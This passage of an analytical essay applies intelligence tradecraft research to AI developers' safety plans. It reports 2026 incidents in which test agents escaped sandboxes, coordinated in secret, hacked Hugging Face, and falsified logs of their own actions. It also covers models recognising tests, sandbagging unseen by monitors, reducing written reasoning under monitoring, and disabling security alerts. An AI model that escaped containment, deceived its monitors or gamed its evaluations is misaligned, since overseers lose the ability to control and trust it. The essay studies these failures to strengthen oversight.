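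This is surprising, because almost everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed mentioned that many analysts find the techniques too slow, especially for papers with short deadlines. Both findings can be true, because Coulthart compared analysts under more time pressure with analysts under less. If those with weeks to spare avoid the techniques as often as those with hours, the comparison would show no effect of deadlines. Some analysts may also say "I don't have time" as a tactful way of saying that a technique isn't worth the time. But a survey of 80 people could miss a modest effect of deadlines, so the interviewees may be partly right.

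Training may be linked to use because it gives analysts the skill and confidence to use a technique, or because analysts who already like the techniques sign up for more courses. Even if training does increase use, it may not improve judgment. The British analysts who learned ACH in half a day became more thorough, but most of them ignored the base rates.

Coulthart and two colleagues later ran a small survey at a fusion centre, an office where American federal, state and local agencies share intelligence. Coulthart said it confirmed that most analysts think the techniques are useful, but not for themselves. An agency that asked its staff only whether they approved of the techniques would therefore get a misleadingly favourable answer.

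Managers can try to close the gap by making a technique compulsory. Artner and colleagues' focus group included analysts who had to use the techniques, and a senior Defense Intelligence Agency officer told the researchers that his agency was training all new analysts in four of them. The researchers cautioned that a technique is unlikely to help once it becomes a box-ticking exercise. For example, an analyst told to add an ACH matrix to a finished draft can adjust the rows until the matrix agrees with the draft.

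Senior CIA officials advised bringing in specialists in method at the start of a project, before anyone has a draft to defend, and Artner and colleagues proposed studying this idea. Advocates say that using a technique early saves time later in editing and in getting other offices to agree. A manager could check with little effort whether analysts are using a technique only for show by asking them to record their judgment and their confidence before and after using it. If neither ever changes over fifty papers, the technique is probably not affecting the analysis.

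### How officials grade a paper

Officials in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence already score samples of the agencies' finished papers against the standards in Directive 203. Two evaluators assess each paper separately and then discuss their scores, and a third checks the result. Artner and colleagues suggested comparing the scores of papers that used a technique with those of papers that did not. This comparison would not show whether the technique caused any difference, and it would be useful only if different evaluators gave the same paper similar scores.

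Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman ran two experiments on that question in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*. They adapted the officials' rating scale, on which an evaluator marks most standards as poor, fair, good or excellent, and dropped one of its nine standards, consistency with earlier analysis. The reports answered invented reasoning problems that contained all the information needed to solve them. Experts who knew the problems well had already rated the reports for quality.

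In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students read the scale and then scored 27 reports, with three students scoring each. In the second, 36 other students first spent 45 minutes in groups of two or three agreeing on marks for a practice report. The table shows the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when scores for the same report differ as much as scores for different reports. The weighted score counts evidence and reasoning more than presentation.

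| | Without practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters, equal weights | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Agreement between raters, weighted score | 0 | 0.49 |
| Correlation with the experts, equal weights | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with the experts, weighted score | 0.26 | 0.51 |

Marcoci and colleagues were cautiously optimistic, since 45 minutes of training seemed to help a lot and professional evaluators get far more. But the estimates are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the agreement of 0.61 runs from slightly below zero to 0.89.

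Two features of the design probably exaggerate the improvement. First, the second experiment used 13 reports on which the first students had agreed least. Some of that disagreement was presumably due to chance, so agreement would have risen somewhat on a second try even without practice. Second, students who had practised together then scored the same report, so the researchers were comparing the scores of people who had just settled on a common reading of the scale. Another group might have settled on a different reading. The researchers found that practice made a negligible difference to the reliability of a single rater working alone, and concluded that agencies should always grade in teams.

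With practice, raters agreed more about how well a report expressed uncertainty, considered alternatives, addressed implications and used pictures, but they still disagreed substantially about its sources, logic and accuracy. The techniques reliably supply alternatives, and evaluators can easily see whether a paper lists them. In any comparison of papers written with and without the techniques, a technique could therefore raise a paper's score without improving its argument.

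The accuracy standard does not measure whether a judgment was right. In the version Marcoci and colleagues used, an evaluator marks the judgment as unclear, conditioned or unconditioned, and an unconditioned one scores highest. The flat statement in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons would have scored well. Evaluators can hardly check whether a forecast is right when they grade it before the outcome is known, so nobody can use the score as evidence that papers are becoming more accurate.

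Thomas Fingar, the first head of analysis under the Director of National Intelligence, said in 2008 that data on thousands of papers showed the agencies were improving. Rising scores might mean better analysis, or analysts might have learned what evaluators look for. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers have described the agencies as betting heavily that analysts who follow the standards will be more accurate. The historian Richard Immerman has written that a small set of studies seems to show such a link, but Marcoci and colleagues did not have access to them and left the question for later research.

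### Arguing from past failures

Past disasters have probably done more to persuade analysts than any of this research. The CIA's Primer illustrates the key assumptions check, in which analysts list and question the assumptions behind a judgment, with the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002. Many people were looking for a lone white gunman in a white van, but the killers were a Black man and a Black teenager in a blue Chevrolet. Investigators had narrowed their picture of the suspect too early, which the Primer says an explicit check of assumptions could have prevented.

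Anyone who knows how the case ended can see which assumptions to drop. Suppose the investigators had written down five: that the sniper was male, white, alone, trained by the military and driving a white van. Each could be true or false, which gives 32 combinations. The assumption that the sniper was male was true, and so was the one about military training, because the older killer was an army veteran. Dropping all five would have left investigators with almost no way to narrow the search.

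The check could still have been useful. Someone might have pointed out that white vans are so common that witnesses would notice one near almost any crime, so the sightings were weak evidence. But nobody ran the check in 2002, so we don't know whether it would have corrected the investigators' mistake or sent them after a different wrong suspect.

The CIA's 2013 training aid on surprise is based on a senior analyst's 2010 study of more than two dozen surprises that American, British, French, Israeli and Soviet intelligence services had suffered since 1939. The analyst sorted them into sudden hostile acts, such as the attack on Pearl Harbor; sudden failures of a system, such as the fall of the Shah; and slow transformations, such as China's economic rise. The aid recommends pre-mortems for every type, along with close attention to reports that don't fit the usual picture.

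All the cases are surprises, which limits what anyone can learn from them. Suppose analysts dismissed odd reports before 20 of 25 surprises. If they also dismissed odd reports in 80% of the periods when nothing happened, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the dismissals do not help predict a surprise. A study of surprises alone cannot show how often analysts dismiss odd reports when nothing happens. It also leaves out the times when analysts raised an alarm and nothing followed, and the times when they foresaw the event without any special technique.

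The aid acknowledges that early clues, if any appear, usually seem important only in hindsight, yet it advises analysts to follow them up. If an office received 500 unusual reports a year and spent a day on each, the work would occupy more than two analysts full time, and the review doesn't indicate how many of those reports would lead to anything useful.

The case for studying past surprises rests partly on Klein's account of how experienced people make quick decisions, by recognising a new situation as similar to ones they have met before. Their experience normally includes false alarms. Analysts who study only cases that ended in disaster may learn to recognise similar situations but not how often these turn out to be false alarms.

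Some of these failures may not have been analysts' errors. The aid notes that in some cases policymakers had received warnings but found them inadequate, as Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, said of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. Marcoci and colleagues recount a similar dispute over Iraq. The one American intelligence official who had met Curve Ball, the main source for the claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories, raised doubts about him. A CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curve Ball had or hadn't said, so a better matrix would not have helped.

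Researchers could learn more from history by pairing each surprise with a similar situation that ended without one. They could disguise the names, give analysts only the reports available before the outcome, and randomly assign some analysts to use a technique. Whitesmith's experiment with the Iraqi weapons file came close to this, but it used a single case.

### Adding forecasts to the techniques

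In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, published by RAND in May 2026, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro propose combining the techniques with forecasting. Analysts who use scenario planning or red teams would also write precise questions about the future and answer them with probabilities. The proposal is intended to add to established practice, not replace it. They do not report a trial of the combination.

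The proposal would change What if? analysis in particular, since the council's 2014 paper deliberately left out the likelihood of its event. Some of the analysts whom Artner and colleagues studied thought that putting probabilities on scenarios distracts readers from the less likely ones, while others thought policymakers needed the numbers. The experiments on imagined events support the second group, because people who write a scenario tend to change their estimate of its likelihood anyway, and an unstated estimate is harder to correct.

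Forecasts would also let an agency test a technique on its own work. Suppose that analysts put the chance of an allied president staying in office at 95%, and that a What if? exercise lowers it to 85%. A common way of scoring forecasts, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't, so a lower score is better:

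| | Score at 95% | Score at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| The president stays | 0.0025 | 0.0225 |
| The president falls | 0.9025 | 0.7225 |

The exercise worsens the score by 0.02 each time a president stays and improves it by 0.18 each time one falls. Over many such forecasts, it improves the average score only if more than 10% of the presidents fall. If 5% fall, the exercise has made the analysts' forecasts less accurate.

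A single office would need a long time to find out. With 20 forecasts, it should expect one fall if the true rate is 5% and three if it is 15%, a difference that could easily be luck. With 200 forecasts, it should expect 10 or 30. Several offices could reach 200 sooner by pooling their results, provided they all wrote down their probabilities both before and after the exercise.

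## What AI developers' safety plans assume, and what the 2026 incidents showed

Several intelligence offices can pool 200 forecasts about presidents and score them, but a company deciding whether its next AI system could cause a catastrophe has no such record, because no AI system has yet caused one. The company has to rely on an argument that describes what could go wrong, which safeguards it has, and why it thinks they are enough.

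Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued the first AI safety plan in September 2023, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* from GovAI, an AI policy research institute. A safety case is a more formal version. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries. The 2026 incidents happened before deployment, while companies were still testing their models.

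### What the plans contain

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers a set of "threat models", which are specific ways an AI model could cause a catastrophe. For each one, Anthropic must describe what its models can do, how they behave in tests, which safeguards it uses and how much risk remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and report where its practice departed from the previous plan.

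The policy also lists dangerous abilities and the "strong argument" for safety that any developer should make once a model has them. For example, a company that gives AI systems wide access to its sensitive work should argue that they will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic does not promise to follow the whole list if other developers don't. It reasons that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. Part of the plan therefore depends on a forecast of what competitors will do.

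The Risk Report that Anthropic published in August 2026 shows what such an argument looks like. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a 2026 blog post about the 186-page report, names its three threat models: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers would reject. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument on misalignment, which includes these claims:

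- The models probably can't do much harm covertly, without leaving signs in their written reasoning or actions.
- Severe misalignment that appears in many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.
- Severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations would probably do little harm, though Anthropic is less confident of this.
- Safeguards would probably stop most of the harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about.
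- The list of threats is sufficient. It has eight pathways, including sabotage of safety research, poisoning the training data of later models, and a model copying itself out of the company's control.

Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if the first were false. Heuer wanted analysts to look for this kind of dependence at step 6 of ACH. The sabotage argument in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) began with prior expectations, such as experience with earlier models. This gives the plan a base rate, which ACH lacks, but a base rate taken from earlier models may be too low for a more capable one.

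OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches the "High" level of ability before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. Below "Critical", the framework treats release as the main point of danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 also covers the risk that some models used only inside the company will get around human oversight.

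### Who looks for weaknesses

Anthropic's specialists draft each Risk Report, and colleagues comment on its gaps and weak methods. The draft and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate. They then share the draft and comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

None of these steps is a pre-mortem or requires anyone to list rival explanations for the evidence. The threat models do describe failures, but ones in which an AI system does something terrible. A pre-mortem of the plan itself would be more likely to identify mundane causes, such as a safeguard that nobody had switched on.

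Anthropic recommends that once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, developers should carefully examine whether the systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety. This is the closest the plans come to recommending a search for alternative explanations. Heuer kept the hypothesis of a hidden Indian nuclear test in the matrix for the same reason, that the evidence might have been manipulated. Suppose that a model without covert abilities would pass a set of tests 95% of the time, and a model hiding such abilities would pass 80% of the time. A pass then favours the hypothesis that the model has no covert abilities by only about 1.2 to 1.

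Outside reviewers sometimes test developers' claims more strictly. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model included reviews by an internal "stress-testing" team and by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR later examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that argued the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim. METR's reviewers were sincere dissenters, and in Nemeth's experiments such critics did better than devil's advocates.

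Anthropic has to commission a full outside review only when a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request one (Anthropic, 2026). According to thezvi, it did not request one for the August report.

At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders recommends the level and type of safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. These arrangements specify who reviews a plan but not what exercise the reviewers must carry out.

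### What happened during the tests

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out a task by taking many actions on a computer. Each agent worked in a "sandbox", an isolated virtual computer. Agents nevertheless reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the activity mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release.

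METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Anthropic then reviewed its own past tests. According to thezvi, who apologizes for any errors of interpretation, Anthropic found 141,006 cases in which its models had internet access that nobody intended, including three in which a model hacked a real website.

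These events contradicted several assumptions at once.

| Assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| A tested sandbox keeps agents off the internet | OpenAI's agents first got out in late May; Anthropic's models also had unintended access |
| Agents in separate test runs work separately | About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated |
| Somebody will notice misbehaviour | OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests; Anthropic found its cases only by looking back |
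| An agent that cannot do a task will stop | Agents with apparently impossible tasks kept trying, by increasingly risky means |
| Repairs will restore the isolation | OpenAI's agents were back on the internet by 8 July, the day the company finished rebuilding the affected service |

The first assumption mattered most, because the others depended on it. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do, which was a reasonable risk only if the agents could not reach real systems. The company had tested and validated the sandbox, but such tests show that a sandbox withstands the attacks its testers try, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. A sandbox with undiscovered flaws would have passed nearly as often as one without them, so passing was weak evidence that there were none.

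The fourth assumption has the clearest numerical evidence. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. If agents had sought help regardless of the task, these unsolved tasks would have made up about 22% of the tasks discussed in their messages, but they made up 93%. METR found that agents with broken tasks usually started the search for ways to cheat.

The third assumption failed because of gaps in coverage. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

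Anthropic had a similar gap in a different area. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), its filters against help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Both companies had the safeguard but did not run it everywhere it was needed. Someone who knew the systems could have identified that weakness without any insight into how AI models think.

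### Telling foresight from hindsight

Some documents had named the general danger before this incident, although it is easy to find apparent predictions in hindsight. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 covered internal models that get around oversight. Anthropic's April 2026 update on its Claude Mythos Preview model described the threat of a model misusing powerful access inside an organisation. The eight pathways in Anthropic's August report, which include a model running on its own outside its developer's control, were also familiar to thezvi from earlier documents.

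None of the eight pathways involves an agent breaking out of a test to pass it, although that is close to what happened at OpenAI. He found many of the pathways "cartoonish" in the villainy they required, since most of the harm at OpenAI was a side effect of the agents trying to get a good score. He also rejects the claim that the list is sufficient. A developer that names eight dangers and explains how it has dealt with each has learned little about a ninth, unless it built its defences without those eight in mind. He compares dangers set aside in this way to a "held out test set", data that researchers keep back while training a program.

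The better evidence of foresight comes from inside OpenAI, where people saw the failure before it did serious damage. One agent reached the internet on 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and that month an internal team noticed both the messages and some of the internet access. In early July the agents' activity brought down a shared internal service. The security team opened an incident on 5 July, closed a known weakness, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume. The leaders of that response did not know about the messages noticed in May.

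An outage could have come from ordinary overload, a fault, an intruder or agents working together. Only the last explanation made it likely that agents had been leaving one another messages since May, so the earlier observation of those messages was highly diagnostic. But another team had made that observation, and a matrix would have helped only if somebody had added that team's report as a row. Inquiries into September 11th also stressed the problem of moving reports between offices.

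Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents these signs as missed warnings, and OpenAI agrees that in hindsight some should have triggered an earlier response. As with the CIA's collection of past surprises, there is no count of the equally odd events that led to nothing.

The same gap affects OpenAI's claim about its monitors. The company calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But during its investigation it improved the system's monitoring of the kinds of behaviour involved in the incident, so this may partly be a test with known answers. The claim also needs a false-alarm rate. Suppose 30 of a company's 30,000 test runs are dangerous, and its monitor flags 90% of the dangerous runs and 1% of the others. It would raise 27 true alarms and about 300 false ones. OpenAI now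 expects staff to pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Spending 30 minutes on each of the 327 alerts would take one person about four working weeks.

OpenAI now also requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and tests where models at or above a set capability level use tools, and it is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for stronger safeguards, which is early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting its safety rulebook. Most of these changes address the incident that has just happened, and OpenAI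 warns that future incidents may look different.

Developers can also learn from small failures instead of trying to imagine large ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the standard tests had not covered, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. This is a good argument for watching closely and releasing slowly. But this approach works only if small failures come first and someone who can act hears about them. In May, small failures did come first, but no one who could act heard about them.

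### What the investigators could establish

The outside investigation was unusually open for the industry, but its scope was narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal start as 26 June, though nearly all the records it read were from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the events in training in May, OpenAI's own response or its planned repairs, so the account of the missed warnings relies on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and editing choices.

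Within those limits, the two accounts show why it helps to compare explanations. OpenAI names agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident, which suggests they broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most of the agents already had the correct answers, as OpenAI also reports. This fact is diagnostic because it would be strange if they were after the answers, but it makes sense if they feared that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. A company that accepted the first explanation might have focused on hiding the answers better.

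Some of the evidence was unreliable. Agents had studied how to alter the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Anthropic had treated tampering by AI systems with evidence about themselves as a possibility only for much more capable systems, but it had already occurred on a small scale.

### Language models as analysts

The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". Anthropic plans to use AI to search the logs of its own development work for security threats and other worrying behaviour. Its August Risk Report also includes a review by Claude. According to thezvi, Claude raised one of the same objections he did, about how far developers can trust measurements that they know they will be judged on.

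Few experiments have had language models themselves run ACH, a pre-mortem or devil's advocacy, and none seems to have tested whether this improves a safety plan. The results with people may not carry over. Silent writing may not help a model, which may not hold back in front of a manager the way junior staff do. Averaging could also fail, because copies of one model may all make the same mistake. A model that reviews the case for its own safety may also influence the evidence, a problem METR encountered in the transcripts.

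## Which technique suits which part of an AI safety plan

Nobody seems to have published a trial comparing AI safety plans that went through a structured analytic technique with plans that did not. Whether people or language models do the analysis, a developer therefore has to choose a technique for each part of its plan based on evidence from other fields and on what that part needs.

An invented plan gives the techniques something to work on. A company wants its own engineers to use a new AI model as an agent for three months before it sells the model. Its plan has four parts:

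1. **What the tests show.** In simulated office tasks, the model could have finished sooner by switching off a security monitor, and it never did.
2. **What the safeguards prevent.** Agents work in a sandbox with limited passwords, and a second model reads their reasoning and actions.
3. **When to stop.** The company will pause "if serious concerns emerge".
4. **What happens after a failure.** An incident team will investigate and inform anyone affected.

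The first part draws a conclusion from evidence, so it needs rival explanations. The second describes a system that people built and run, and some of them may know of weaknesses they have not mentioned. The third needs observable signs, and the fourth needs a careful account of consequences.

| Part of the plan | Best match | What it could add | Strength of the evidence | Carried over from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
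| What the tests show | ACH, with probabilities instead of letters | Rival explanations for a good result, and a better choice of the next test | Fair for spotting useful evidence, from one experiment; none for more accurate conclusions | Intelligence analysts |
| What the safeguards prevent | Pre-mortem | Weaknesses that staff know about but have not raised | Fairly good for naming risks; weak for better results | Defence engineers, auditors, officer cadets |
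| When to stop | What if? analysis | Observable signs with thresholds | No direct test; indirect evidence that imagining an event distorts its probability | Students, political experts |
| What happens after a failure | High-impact/low-probability analysis | Precautions that must be in place beforehand | No direct test | Intelligence practice |

The pre-mortem has the strongest evidence of the four techniques, because experienced engineers who used it identified dangers that had troubled a real torpedo fuse project. But an AI agent, unlike a fuse, can look for ways around its designers' precautions, which is a reason to expect less from the pre-mortem for an AI safety plan.

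A team could also use the techniques on other parts of the plan. For example, the CIA's pre-mortem of a judgment can suggest explanations to put in an ACH matrix. But ACH would add little to the second part of the plan, because several safeguards can fail at once and a matrix works best when only one hypothesis can be true.

### Four explanations for a clean safety test

If "misbehaving" means evading the company's controls to finish a task, the clean result has at least four explanations: the model would not misbehave, it would misbehave but recognised the test, it would misbehave if it could but is not yet able to, or it would misbehave but nothing in the test prompted it to.

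The matrix below starts with an invented probability for each explanation and shows how two results change it under Bayes' rule. The second result comes from a more realistic test, in which the model does misbehave.

| | Would not misbehave | Would, but recognises the test | Would, but is not yet able | Would, but the test does not prompt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
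| Chance of a clean result in the first test | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| **After the clean result** | **70.4%** | **9.7%** | **10.2%** | **9.7%** |
| Chance of misbehaviour in the realistic test | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| **After both results** | **27.5%** | **45.7%** | **4.0%** | **22.8%** |

A well-behaved model has only a 98% chance of a clean result because graders sometimes mistake an honest error for misbehaviour. The clean result raises the probability of the first hypothesis only from 70% to about 70.4%, since it was almost certain whichever hypothesis was true. A company that cited it as its main evidence of safety would be relying almost entirely on its starting probability.

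Running more tests of the same kind would not help much, because a model that recognises one of them will probably recognise the rest. If the company ran 50, found nothing and multiplied the likelihood ratios, the calculated odds of a well-behaved model against one that recognises tests would rise from 7:1 to about 33:1. That calculation treats the results as independent, when together they probably provide little more evidence than one.

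The realistic test is much more informative. If the model misbehaves in it, the probability of the first hypothesis falls to about 28%, and the most likely explanation, at about 46%, is that the model recognised the first test. A clean result would also have been more informative, raising the probability of the first hypothesis to about 77%.

Heuer's letters work reasonably well on this problem. An analyst would rate the first result consistent with all four hypotheses and rightly delete it. With the second result, the recognition hypothesis has no marks against it and ranks first. However, "would not misbehave" and "not yet able" each have one mark against them, although the former is about seven times as probable.

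### How often models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Based on published measurements, a developer has good reason to include it in the matrix and to assume that a model with bad tendencies could still produce a clean test result.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes remarked in its written reasoning that a task looked like a test of alignment. These remarks affected how often it misbehaved. OpenAI later looked for their origin and found that, during one stretch of o3's training, the share of alignment-test samples with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability.

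The rates have been higher in newer models. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo reports that Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at maximum effort. Because Astra recognised tests so often and Apollo had only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The small move from 70% to 70.4% reflects the same judgment.

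The trend extends beyond one company. Anthropic found that its Sonnet 5 model mentioned being tested significantly more often than its predecessors did. According to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026), Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models within a few months.

Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses the times it recognizes a test without writing that down. Anthropic described its Mythos 5 model's recognition of tests as "significant, and not always verbalized". Examining a model's internal activity avoids this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models, and in all six it separated test prompts from prompts in real use better than chance.

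The other method is to ask the models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored from 76% to 89%. Within each of the three American companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

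Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on what models notice when nobody asks, provided that the models answer honestly, which the researchers could not check. They also found that models judged conversations with Claude to be more natural than conversations with other models, so including more Claude conversations can change which model seems best at spotting tests.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

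The second hypothesis is that the model recognises the test and restrains itself as a result. Recognition alone is not enough, because a model may recognise a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It tested two Claude models on a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. This statement cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The test took a couple of days and covered one task, and the author calls the result very tentative.

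The first two hypotheses are hard to tell apart, as a change in o3 shows. In one test, the model could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between a late stage of its training and its release, its falsification rate fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and the share of samples in which it reasoned about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing such thoughts down. OpenAI could not yet tell which, and both drops are about equally probable under either explanation.

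Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six models behaved in a test and on similar tasks in real use. The test measured whether a model respects a warning that blocks its way. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use, yet all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

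The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered most. When they guessed correctly, they respected the warning 61.3% of the time. When they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, they respected it only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The researchers caution that they could only roughly match test cases with real ones.

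The matrix therefore lacks a fifth hypothesis, that the model behaves well in real use but badly in tests it misreads. The company's staff could allow for this by raising the chance they assign to a harmless model misbehaving in the realistic test. If they raised it from 5% to 20% for the first and third hypotheses, the probability of "would not misbehave" would end at about 57% instead of 28%. The company's conclusion depends more on this estimate than on anything in the first test, so its staff should spend their time on it.

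### Choosing the next test

In the tribe experiment, ACH most clearly improved analysts' ability to judge which evidence was useful. A developer can use the matrix for the same purpose, to find tests whose results would differ under different hypotheses.

To check whether its model recognizes tests, the company could replay real work. OpenAI gave Astra 54,218 past tasks from its own engineers and simulated the tools' responses. When a judge model compared a replay with the original, it mistook the replay for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks where neither model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated recognition is therefore less likely to explain the improvement,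 but unstated recognition could still account for part of it.

The company can test whether the model is able to misbehave by ordering it to do so in a closed setting. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing, Astra succeeded. A developer with that result can no longer argue that its model is not yet able to misbehave in that way. However, the test can miss an ability that the model hides. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that a model could underperform on a test of dangerous skills if it recognises that a high score could lead to retraining or withdrawal.

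The company has to vary the situation to check whether the test prompts the behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra very difficult simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules did not mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When the rules more explicitly ruled out internet use, Astra did so in 2 of 500. A developer that had tested only the second version might have reported almost no attacks. The institute adds that Astra often suspected the exercise was simulated, and that it doesn't yet know how much this influenced the attacks.

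### A pre-mortem on the safeguards

The company's second claim is that its safeguards would stop a misbehaving agent. To test this claim, the company could hold a pre-mortem with the people who run the sandbox, the monitor and the alerts, some engineers who will use the agents, and a few outsiders. The outsiders might include a security specialist from another industry and someone from an organisation that has tested other developers' models. Insiders know where the safeguards have been awkward to use, and outsiders are more likely to question what everyone in the company takes for granted.

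A facilitator from outside the safeguards team tells them that three months have passed and that an agent has been copying customer data to an outside server for nine days. Everyone then writes a private list of reasons before anyone speaks. The facilitator asks for a second list containing only causes that the company could have prevented, to keep people from blaming bad luck. The lists might include these:

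- The monitor covered engineers' work but not the machines where staff run tests.
- Alerts arrived at a weekend, when nobody was on duty to read them.
- An engineer lent the agent her own password because the restricted account was slow.
- The monitor relied on the agent's written reasoning, and the new model wrote less of it.

The 2026 incidents included gaps in coverage like the first one. There is also some reason to fear the last, because OpenAI found that merely telling Astra about a monitor that reads its reasoning could lead it to write much less, and occasionally to escape notice. Real causes can be more mundane. According to Infobae, a user at OpenAI once told an agent not to send messages on Slack, an office chat service, and the agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them. Someone could think of that cause without a theory of machine motives,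 but they would have to know that the alerts go through Slack.

The facilitator can also learn from the private lists who is really worried and could be a sincere critic. If the facilitator reads the reasons aloud without names, an engineer can report a colleague's shortcut without accusing anyone. Some staff will hold back in front of outsiders, so a company could collect the insiders' lists first. Outsiders may also need to sign confidentiality agreements.

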